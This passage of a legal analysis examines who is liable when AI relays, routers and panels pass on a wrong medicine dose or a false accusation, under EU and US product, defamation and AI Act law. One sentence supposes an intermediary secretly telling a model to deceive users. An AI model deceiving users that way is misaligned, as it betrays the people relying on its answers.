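The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, certain damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A claimant can recover money lost as a result of such damage, including wages lost through an injury. But if an AI agent transfers someone's savings to the wrong account and causes no other damage, the directive provides no claim. It could provide one if the agent deleted that person's family photographs. US product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

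JPMorgan, the largest US bank, illustrates how much this gap can matter. On an October 2026 earnings call, its executives warned that customers could be liable if an agent using their login details took an unwanted action (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). The bank was also blocking outside agents that it detected trying to use customers' login details (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). On 27 October, it changed its terms so that customers who let an outside AI into their accounts accept all risks and losses, including those from unintended actions, as far as the law allows (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026).

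US banking rules usually limit a consumer's loss from a lost or stolen card to $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days. However, Colliander explains that if a customer gives someone access, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Neither courts nor regulators have decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says the federal limit may not apply when agents are involved.

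The company that sold the agent might be the obvious one to sue instead. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer under the directive, but that the directive does not cover lost money. To recover it, the customer would have to rely on the contract or other national law, and the seller's contract may contain a disclaimer like those of the model suppliers. The proposed EU liability rules would have to cover financial loss to close this gap.

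### The dosage example under both systems

Suppose the company releases its health app in the EU in January 2027, when the new rules apply, and the user takes the tenfold dose there. If the court treats the answer as a failure of the software, the app company is probably liable whichever intermediary it used, because it sold the app under its own name and was responsible for the components. A notice telling users to consult a doctor would count in its favour, but it probably wouldn't make a tenfold dose acceptable in an app that people use to ask about doses.

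In the US, the user's best product claim against the app company would focus on the missing dose check. A claim that the words were wrong would run into the distinction in *Garcia*. The other companies' liability depends on what caused the error.

#### A relay and a faulty model

Suppose the app company named the model, the relay forwarded the question correctly, and the model gives the tenfold dose wherever it runs. The relay's own software wasn't defective, so under EU law the relay probably isn't liable as a component manufacturer. It might still be liable as a distributor of the model if it couldn't identify its supplier or a liable company in the EU. If it was the first to bring a foreign model to the EU market, it might be liable as an importer even if it identified somebody else.

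The developer may be liable for a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer creates or supplies outside commercial activity. This could protect a university that published a model for research. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would have a much weaker case for the exemption. The app company can't claim the exemption for its own commercial product, even if the model inside is exempt.

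A US court would probably not hold the relay liable. Section 5 covers companies that distribute defective components, so the user could try to sue the relay for supplying the model. But the user would first have to convince the court that the model is a product and that it is defective.

#### A router that picks an unsuitable model

Suppose the model is adequate for general use, but the router rated the dosage question as easy and sent it to that model to save money. Under EU law, the router is a component of the app, and a router that regularly treats medical questions this way could be defective. The router's operator and the app company would then be jointly liable. The operator could avoid liability by proving that the fault came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. This defence would be strong if the app company had put a model in the pool that the router's documentation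 said was unsuitable for medicine, but weak if the company had used the default settings of a router whose operator promises to find the right model.

In the US, the user could argue that the router itself was defectively designed, since its maker could have programmed it to send medical questions to stronger models. The participation rule fits less naturally, because section 5 concerns the product's design, and the app company designed the app without the router company's help. Still, the router chooses which component the app will use for every question, and one could call that substantial participation in integrating the component.

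In either system, the developer has a good defence if its model was sound and the router sent it an unsuitable task. If the host caused the error by running the model at low precision, the user would have a better claim against the host than against the router's operator, unless the operator knew that the host was unreliable and kept sending it medical questions.

#### A panel that adds the error

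Suppose three models give the correct dose and the panel's final step multiplies it by ten. The three developers would probably owe nothing, because the components they supplied were sound. The panel's operator supplied the part that failed, so it would probably be liable alongside the app company in the EU, and in the US it couldn't rely on the protection for suppliers of sound components. The developer of the model that wrote the final text might also be liable if the error came from that model rather than from the operator's instructions.

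### Whether a panel is a new product

The user's claim would be even stronger if the panel's operator were the manufacturer of a new product, because the operator would then also be liable for defective models inside the panel. The operator could dispute each of the argument's four premises.

1. *A panel does something that its members don't do separately.* It compares several answers and writes another one. The operator could reply that some panels merely select an answer by majority vote, and that OpenRouter's Fusion doesn't use its panel for every question.
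2. *The operator designs the combination.* It chooses the default members, the order of the steps and the merging instructions. But if the app company selects the members and writes the instructions, it did much of the design work itself.
3. *The panel is software and therefore a product.* The operator could say that it sells a service, and that each merged answer is information. In the EU, the argument about a service is weak, since the directive covers related services as components. The argument about information is stronger, for the same reasons as with the app's own answer. In the US, a court could go either way on both.
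4. *The company that develops a product is its manufacturer.* The EU definition says this almost directly. The operator could reply that the user bought a health app and never saw the panel, so the panel is at most a component of the app.

The last objection doesn't help the operator much. A component can have components of its own, as a car's engine does, and the maker of a defective engine usually can't escape liability just because another company made the faulty valve. If one member of the panel supplied the wrong dose and the merging step let it through, the operator still sold a panel that gave a dangerous answer.

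The objection about design is more serious, because it depends on how the customer used the panel. If the customer kept the default members and instructions, OpenRouter made nearly all the choices that could have prevented the error. A customer that chose all three replacement models and wrote the instructions for merging their answers has a much weaker claim that OpenRouter manufactured the result.

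## Whose statement a false answer is

Product liability covers little beyond injuries and damaged property, so it does not help a person whose reputation suffers from a false answer. In another invented example, a user asks the health app about a local pharmacist, Anna Weber, and the app falsely answers that a court convicted her of selling fake medicine. Weber has never used the app, but customers start to avoid her shop. To sue, she has to show that the accusation is legally somebody's statement.

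Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, in this case Weber. Two other kinds of claim protect people who receive false information. A person who relied on careless advice and lost money can sue for negligent misrepresentation. Consumer law forbids businesses from misleading their customers, and a regulator or consumer association can often act even if no customer has lost anything.

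### Speaker, publisher and conduit

A speaker makes a statement, and a publisher communicates it to others. In defamation law, telling one other person counts as publication, so a private answer to a single user can be defamatory. A publisher that repeats somebody else's accusation, such as a newspaper that prints a reader's letter, is generally as liable as the person who first made it. A conduit, such as a telephone company, carries other people's words without choosing or changing them and generally isn't liable for them. A distributor, such as a bookshop, falls in between, because it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory.

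In the US, a speaker or publisher must also be at fault to be liable. A private person like Weber normally must prove at least carelessness. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

German law lets Weber obtain an order to stop the statement without proving fault, but it distinguishes a company that makes a statement from one that only helps spread it. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court ruling, explains that an ordinary search engine has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A company can also adopt another party's words as its own if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for them.

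### Companies that answered for their own chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page of the site gave the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

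In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information through its chatbot, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or its chatbot said. Rivers replied that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that customers needn't check one part of a website against another. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature, so we can't tell from the decision whether another company supplied it.

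In a German case, a consumer association sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, because the company's website chatbot wrongly described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic surgery. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously, and that an outside contractor had built it and trained it only on accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify in May 2026 but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

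The Hamm court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to patients. After the complaint, Aesthetify stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter on the German word for a medical specialist, which showed that it controlled the tool. The court also held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work. Of the rulings described here, this one comes closest to the case of a company using another company's model, though the court did not discuss whose language model ran inside the chatbot.

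Both cases concerned what a business told customers about itself, which it could easily have checked. A health app has no similar knowledge of Anna Weber.

### False statements about other people

The Munich case did concern outsiders. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, stated that a publishing house was known for dishonest practices and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The publisher said the AI had confused it with unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction against most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

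The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and structure and, more importantly, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court noted that only Google could influence the AI's algorithms and that Google could have checked the overview against its sources. If Google had to react only to obvious violations, victims might have no remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for a sentence those sites never published. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google could still appeal in June, when DPA published *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026).

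A Hamburg court had taken a similar approach to xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. In September 2025, it issued a preliminary injunction over a post on Grok's public account, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. Heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that the post falsely claimed taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. Google and xAI each ran their own AI, so neither court had to choose between a developer and an intermediary.

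In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely answered that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) points to ChatGPT's accuracy warnings and the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the answer. Walters also failed to prove negligence or damage. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations can't have acted with actual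 malice.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. He alleges that its AI made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including invented sexual assaults and criminal convictions. He says he warned Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two written notices shortly before the first of these statements. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, held that ignored notices could help prove actual malice if the people at Google responsible for the AI's output knew about them. Google's accuracy warnings did not end the case, because the judge had no evidence of their wording or of who saw them.

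This was a ruling on the pleadings, as in *Garcia*, so Starbuck has not yet proved anything. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge did not decide that question. Starbuck also relies on an alleged AI-generated confession that Google designed its AI to harm political opponents. Calvert (2026) highlights this "sensational" theory of actual malice in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The confession is poor evidence without records of how Google built the system, because a system that generates false accusations could also generate a false confession.

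Several other disputes have produced no ruling on who is responsible for a false answer. According to the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025. The solar company Wolf River Electric claims that a false AI Overview cost it $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026, a federal court sent the company's case against Google back to a Minnesota state court on procedural grounds.

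### The nearest case to a router

None of these court rulings concerns a relay, a router or a panel. The nearest case is an investigation by the Italian Competition Authority (2026) into how NOVA AI, a service that gives consumers access to several companies' chatbots, informed users about false answers. The authority closed the case in April 2026 without finding an infringement. In return, NOVA AI's operator agreed to tell consumers that the service only provides a single interface to those chatbots, "without aggregating or processing their responses".

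That description fits a conduit. But according to AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026), an opinion from Italy's communications regulator, the authority had earlier described the operator's main business as managing an AI system called NOVA, which sounds much less like a conduit. The commitment governs what the operator tells consumers and doesn't settle whether it would be liable to someone like Weber. A panel operator could not truthfully make the same commitment.

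### Section 230

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider". That term includes anyone responsible, even partly, for creating or developing the information.

In October 2025, a Delaware judge dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over a man's Snapchat communications with a girl he later assaulted. Section 230 applied because the communications came from third parties, according to Mealey's *Delaware Judge Tosses Suit Against Snap, Verizon, Apple* (2025). In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 still protected the service after it was notified of a defamatory post.

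Whether Section 230 covers text written by AI is disputed. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that a company whose model composed a sentence at least partly created it, and so has no immunity. The other side argues that a model rearranges other people's information in response to a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. That argument is weak when the accusation appears nowhere in the material the model used. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so the Delaware ruling does not settle the dispute.

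An intermediary could use the argument against developers in its own defence. If the developer or host created the false answer, a relay only passed on another party's information, which Section 230 protects. The app company could try the same defence if it displayed the answer unchanged, but its own instructions may have contributed to the answer's false accusation.

### One accusation through three intermediaries

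Weber would probably sue the app company first, because it presented the accusation under its own name. *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling suggest that a court would not let the company blame the chatbot. She might also sue the intermediary, especially if the app company had little money.

#### The relay passes it on unchanged

A relay chooses neither the model nor the words. Section 230 would probably protect it in the US. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for a "mere conduit", which must not start a transmission, choose its recipient, or select or change its content. It's uncertain whether that rule covers a model's answers, since lawmakers had ordinary internet traffic in mind. Even if it does, a court can order the relay to stop a violation.

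Weber's best argument against a relay would be that it presented the answer as its own. That argument could succeed if the relay offered a chat service under its own brand and users couldn't tell that another company's model had replied. The conduit defence would also fail if the relay had secretly added instructions that caused the accusation. Otherwise, treating a relay as the speaker would make it responsible for checking every sentence it carried, including answers in fields it knows nothing about.

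#### The router chose the model that wrote it

A router affects how likely a false accusation is. If it sends questions about real people to a cheap model that makes up facts it lacks, some of those people will be falsely described as having criminal convictions. Weber could argue that the operator designed this process and profited from it, as Google did with its overviews. She could add that the operator can instruct models and filter their answers, which is how Aesthetify showed its control over its chatbot.

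The operator could reply that the router chose a model before the answer existed and never checked what the model wrote. The Munich court relied on Google's influence over the AI's algorithms, whereas a router's operator usually can't change the models in its pool. An agency that sends a writer to a newspaper doesn't publish the resulting article, although it may have been careless in choosing the writer.

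That seems the better comparison, because a claim for careless selection fits the router's conduct better than a claim that it accused Weber. In the US, the operator would answer that choosing whose material to carry is typical of a publisher, so Section 230 should bar the careless selection claim too. The operator would find it harder to defend sending more questions about Weber to the same model after learning of the false accusation.

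#### The panel created it while merging

Suppose three models each write a true draft. One mentions a routine inspection of Weber's pharmacy, another reports that a court convicted a different pharmacist in the same town, and the third gives Weber's career history. The panel merges these drafts into the false statement that a court convicted Weber.

This is very close to the Munich case. The merged answer has its own words and structure, and its accusation appears in none of its sources. If the panel's operator were not the speaker, Weber could not hold the developers of the three drafting models responsible instead, because their drafts contained no accusation against her. The operator also had the drafts and could have checked the final text against them. In the US, merging drafts into a new accusation looks like creating or developing information, so Section 230 would probably not protect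 the operator.

The operator's best reply is that the final sentence came from another developer's model, and that it had no control over how that model was trained. As in product liability, this reply is stronger if the app company designed the panel. But someone who hires a ghostwriter still makes the resulting statement. Of the three intermediaries, an operator that designed the panel itself has the weakest claim to be a conduit. A panel that picks one draft by vote and returns it unchanged is closer to a router.

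### Notice and correction

An intermediary can't remove a false belief from a model it doesn't train, but it may not need to. As Aesthetify's quick fix shows, it can change the model's inputs and outputs instead. If Weber complains, several companies could do something about the problem, though none of their measures would fix it completely.

| Measure | Who could take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
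| Tell the model not to say that Weber has a conviction | Application company, or an intermediary that can add instructions | The model may ignore it, and a different model may react differently |
| Block answers that link her name to a crime | Application company or intermediary | It also blocks true reports about another Anna Weber |
| Send questions about her to other models | Router | Other models may make the same error |
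| Compare the merged answer with the drafts | Panel operator | It misses errors that were already in a draft |
| Send a correction to earlier readers | Application company | It needs records of who received the answer |
| Retrain the model | Model developer | Copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded don't change |

Filtering one sentence may not be enough. The accusations on Starbuck's list range from sexual assault to shooting a man in the leg, so a filter written for one would have missed many of the others. The operator of a relay that runs in an enclave has a good argument for being a conduit, but the operator can't search the traffic for Weber's name.

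A useful notice should include the question, the answer, the date and the reason the answer is false. Weber may have only a customer's screenshot, so the app company would have to supply the routing record. The intermediary could then forward her complaint to the host and the developer. A court could reasonably expect even a relay to forward the complaint. It could also expect a router to stop using the model for questions about her, and a panel operator to repair its merging step.

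The speed of correction also matters, and each company in a chain could add its own delay. The Munich publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address, so the lawyers used its online form. They reported that a similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, but the court still granted the injunction.

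In the US, the effect of a notice depends on Section 230. If its immunity applies, an intermediary can ignore Weber's complaint without becoming liable for the accusation. If it doesn't, an ignored complaint may help to prove that a company was at fault, but only if that company knew of the complaint. A notice that reached only the router would not be evidence of what the developer knew.

Under German law, a company that has made an unlawful statement is normally expected to promise in writing not to repeat it and to pay a penalty if it does. Aesthetify repaired its chatbot but refused to sign, so the Hamm court found that a risk of repetition remained. A router's operator that signed would risk the penalty for every model in its pool, including any it added later. The safest way to keep the promise would be to block all answers about Weber, including true ones.

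## Provider, deployer and modifier in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that the EU amended in July 2026, sets duties that companies must meet before anyone is harmed, whereas lawsuits over wrong doses and false accusations begin afterward. It also covers companies outside the EU that sell models or AI systems in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company's duties depend on its role, so a router's operator first has to work out which role it has, if any.

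### The roles

The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which adds the parts people need to use it, such as an interface. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

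Four roles matter here:

- A *provider of a general-purpose model* develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free.
- A *provider of an AI system* does the same with a system. If the system contains a model, the Act calls the company a "downstream provider".
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity.
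- A *downstream modifier*, a term from the guidelines, changes a general-purpose model that another company developed. It becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change is large enough.

In the dosage example, the developer of the open-weight model is the model provider, and the app company is the system provider. A clinic that gave the app to its nurses would be a deployer. A patient who uses it at home has no role and no duties. (Hosting a model doesn't by itself make a company a provider under the Act.)

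### Where the intermediaries fit

The Act doesn't define a role for intermediaries as such. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, so a company that resells access to a model already on sale there isn't its provider. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer who uploads a model to another company's online repository is still the provider. The Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, not for models. A marketplace that sells access to 400 other companies' models may therefore have no role under the Act for any of them.

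Routers and panels look more like systems. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The Auto Router infers from a question which model should answer it, and a panel writes text. The operator sells both under its own name, so it is probably the provider of an AI system. It could argue that it supplies only a part and that the health app is the system. The guidelines' examples of providers include neither a router nor a panel, so the question is open until a regulator or court decides it.

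| Company | Likely role | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | None | Whether adding filters or instructions makes it a system provider |
| Marketplace | None for the models it lists | Who the provider is when a developer has excluded the EU |
| Router | System provider | Whether choosing a model is enough to count as a system |
| Maker of fallback software | None, if the customer writes the list of substitutes | Whether an automatic choice of substitutes makes it a router |
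| Panel | System provider | Whether the whole panel could count as a model |
| Chat service under its own brand | System provider | Whether the brand also makes it a model provider |
| Inference host | None, if it names the developer | Whether running the model at lower precision modifies it |

If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system there becomes the model's provider. A company that routes requests among models from many countries could, without noticing, become the provider of a model whose training it knows nothing about. A marketplace that only sells access to models doesn't build them into a system, so the provider might instead be the app company that bought access there.

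A panel fits the term "system" better than "model" because it consists of several models and software that passes text between them. It might still count as a model, since the Act doesn't define "AI model" and customers call a panel the same way they call a model.

A company that sells another developer's finished model under its own brand hasn't developed the model, so the definition of a model provider doesn't obviously cover the company. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, argues that the company should still count as the provider because it lends the model its reputation. Their example is a "Prompt Company" that offers its staff GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT". They would let the company avoid the role by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". That exception seems too generous, since many trademarks are invented words, and an invented name hides the real developer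 just as well. The argument is unlikely to apply to a service that names the developer of each model.

### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system to keep logs, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. High-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. AI that forms part of certain regulated products can also be high-risk. For example, an app meant to work out a patient's dose could be high-risk because it would probably be a medical device, while an app that only explains medicines probably isn't high-risk.

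Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that it didn't build in three ways.

*Rebranding.* The company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.

A company that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, this happens to a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, even if staff check every result. The same would happen to a company that used a general router this way. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. OpenRouter's standard terms don't rule this out, so if the Auto Router is an AI system, OpenRouter could owe such a customer more help than its contract offers.

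A company makes a *substantial modification* when it changes a system in a way that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. Suppose an app company has a dosage system assessed with five models, and the router's operator later adds a sixth that gets doses wrong. The operator made the change, so it could become the provider of the dosage system. It would object that it changed only its own service and that the app company's settings allowed the new model. The app company can avoid this dispute by limiting which models the router can use, or by covering planned additions in the assessment.

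Article 25 also contains the one rule that clearly applies to intermediaries, whatever other role they have. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A router is a service or a component under any interpretation. OpenRouter's standard terms would probably not meet this requirement, because they leave evaluation to the customer and ban red teaming without prior approval. The host's service is also part of the system, so the app company might need an agreement with a host it has never dealt with. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

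### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a general-purpose model to become the provider of the changed version. The European Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if its modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

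For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is 6 × 10²³. A health company that trained it further on 100 million tokens of medical text would use about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. It would stay far below the threshold even if the training badly damaged the model's answers about doses.

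If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². In the example, that is one-eighteenth of the ordinary threshold, so a developer that withholds the figure can cause its customers to become providers after much smaller modifications.

The Commission chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and because a modification that large usually involves a lot of new data. It accepts that few modifications cross the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A modifier that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the data it used, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

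It is unclear how firm the threshold is. The guidelines describe it as only indicative, which leaves room to treat a drastic change as significant even if it takes little compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, presents it as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

#### Why routing and merging use no training compute

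A router trains none of the models it chooses among, so D in the formula is zero and its modification of those models is zero too. The same is true of a panel that merges answers, a hidden instruction, a filter and a fallback list. Lowering a model's precision usually takes little or no further training. A router does need training of its own, but that training doesn't change any other company's model, and software that only sorts questions is too narrow to be a general-purpose model.

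All of these can still change what the user receives. In the earlier example, sending more of the harmful requests to the less safe of two models more than tripled the share that got an unsafe answer. The Commission's underlying test doesn't apply either, because it covers changes to a model, and the routing changed the system without changing either model.

Some developers merge two models into one by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it counts the computing power that went into both. If two separately trained models each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the systemic-risk threshold without any further training. (In practice, people mostly merge versions of the same base model, whose training would presumably count once.) A panel that asked the same two models and merged their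 answers would add nothing to either model's total, although it might be just as capable.

### Two analyses of modified models

Hacker and Holweg, who worked from the Commission's consultation draft, accept the one-third rule only as a starting point, because small amounts of extra training can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways and computing power doesn't measure changes made through filters, system prompts or retrieved documents. They would add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the change. A company would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or the check revealed a major new risk. A model that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would usually pass, but one that retrieves them from a nuclear oversight agency would not.

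Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, says it is unclear when a modifier becomes a provider and urges regulators to set criteria. He suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the modifier has adapted it for a high-risk use. He doesn't discuss the one-third rule, which was eleven months old when his article appeared.

The two analyses disagree about high-risk use. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that uses a model to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but that the original developer normally remains the provider of the model. Their view fits the Act better, because the Act sets separate duties for models and systems. Teichmann's criterion would make the same company responsible for documenting a model it may hardly have changed.

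They also differ on whether there can be cases in which nobody is responsible. Teichmann derives the Act's duties from four principles: who controls the AI, who benefits from it, who can foresee the harm, and who can prevent it. He concludes that under this framework nobody can escape responsibility by blaming others. Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that trains an existing model further on hate speech. They argue that if the duties applied only to the original developer, nobody would have to test the resulting model.

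Neither analysis discusses routers. Hacker and Holweg's wider test would probably not cover ordinary routing. In one example, an assistant for factory maintenance retrieves outdated instructions and workers get hurt. Hacker and Holweg see this as a fault in the system and leave it to tort law and the high-risk rules. A router that sends a dosage question to a weak model resembles that case. Their test could, however, cover an intermediary that secretly told a model to deceive users.

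Teichmann's principles give a router's operator duties that the Act's roles may not. The operator controls which model answers, can foresee that medical questions will arrive, earns money from each request and has live data on how models and hosts perform. But his list of actors, which runs from model providers and fine-tuners to integrators and deployers, has no exact match for a router. The nearest is the integrator, who decides what a system is for, whereas the operator of a general router leaves that decision to its customers.

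### What documents a router could receive and pass on

Article 53 requires model providers to keep two sets of documents. The fuller set describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Regulators can ask for it. A shorter set is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and Annex XII lists its minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses its provider accepts
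- its release date, licence, architecture and size
- the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data.

These documents must also give system providers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. But Annex XII doesn't list test results among the required contents. The health app company could learn how long a question the model accepts but not how often it gets doses wrong, unless the developer publishes that elsewhere, for example in a system card. The documents also describe the model as its developer released it, not the lower-precision copy that a particular host runs.

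It is unclear whether a router can demand these documents. Developers owe this duty to providers of AI systems, so a router that counts as one can ask for them, but a relay with no role under the Act can't. The app company is a system provider and can ask, but it may have no contract with the developer. Article 53 doesn't limit the duty to direct customers, but a developer could point out that the Act defines a downstream provider partly by reference to contractual relations. If a developer refuses, a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, through a channel it opened in August.

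Even a router entitled to request these documents would receive an incomplete set. The European Commission exempts many free and open-source models from both sets of documents if the developer doesn't charge for the model, publishes the weights and the main facts about architecture and use, and lets anyone use, change and share it. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Very small models may fall outside the rules. A missing document therefore doesn't show that a developer has broken the law.

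A complete set of documents could be too long for the app company to reasonably read. If the documents for each of 400 models ran to ten pages, the company would receive 4,000 pages, and more with every release. It could reduce this to fifty pages by restricting its pool to five models. Otherwise, the router's operator would have to read the documents instead.

The operator could realistically keep a short record for each model, listing its developer, exact version, licence, permitted uses and EU status, and linking to the full documentation. It could add details that only it and the host know, such as the numerical precision of each copy. It could also tell customers when the record changes and let them exclude models that have no documentation.

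Teichmann proposes several measures that would make this easier. Regulators would endorse a standard format for model documents, and developers would post these documents on one public website. The AI Office would publish standard contract clauses requiring model providers to supply the Annex XII information and warn customers about newly discovered risks. The warnings could matter most in the dosage example. If the developer found that its model confused adult and child doses, the app company would learn of it only if the router passed the warning on, so the clauses would have to bind intermediaries too.

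### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The first appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

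| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency to users; the Commission's powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions; marking of AI output by certain systems that were already on sale before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
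| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses such as CV sorting (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules. Under the Act, a company that uses a router to screen job applicants doesn't yet need a conformity assessment or a written agreement with the router's supplier. For a dosage app that is high-risk as a medical device, the postponed rules apply from August 2028.

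The transparency rules do apply. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A panel operator that counts as a system provider could therefore have to mark its merged answers. But the duty to disclose AI doesn't include naming the model, so the health app's users may not know which one replied.

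The AI Office supervises model providers, and also systems whose provider made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. ChatGPT, including its internal router, therefore falls under the AI Office. With an independent router, the AI Office would supervise the companies behind the models and a national authority would supervise the router, so investigating one wrong dose could require both authorities.

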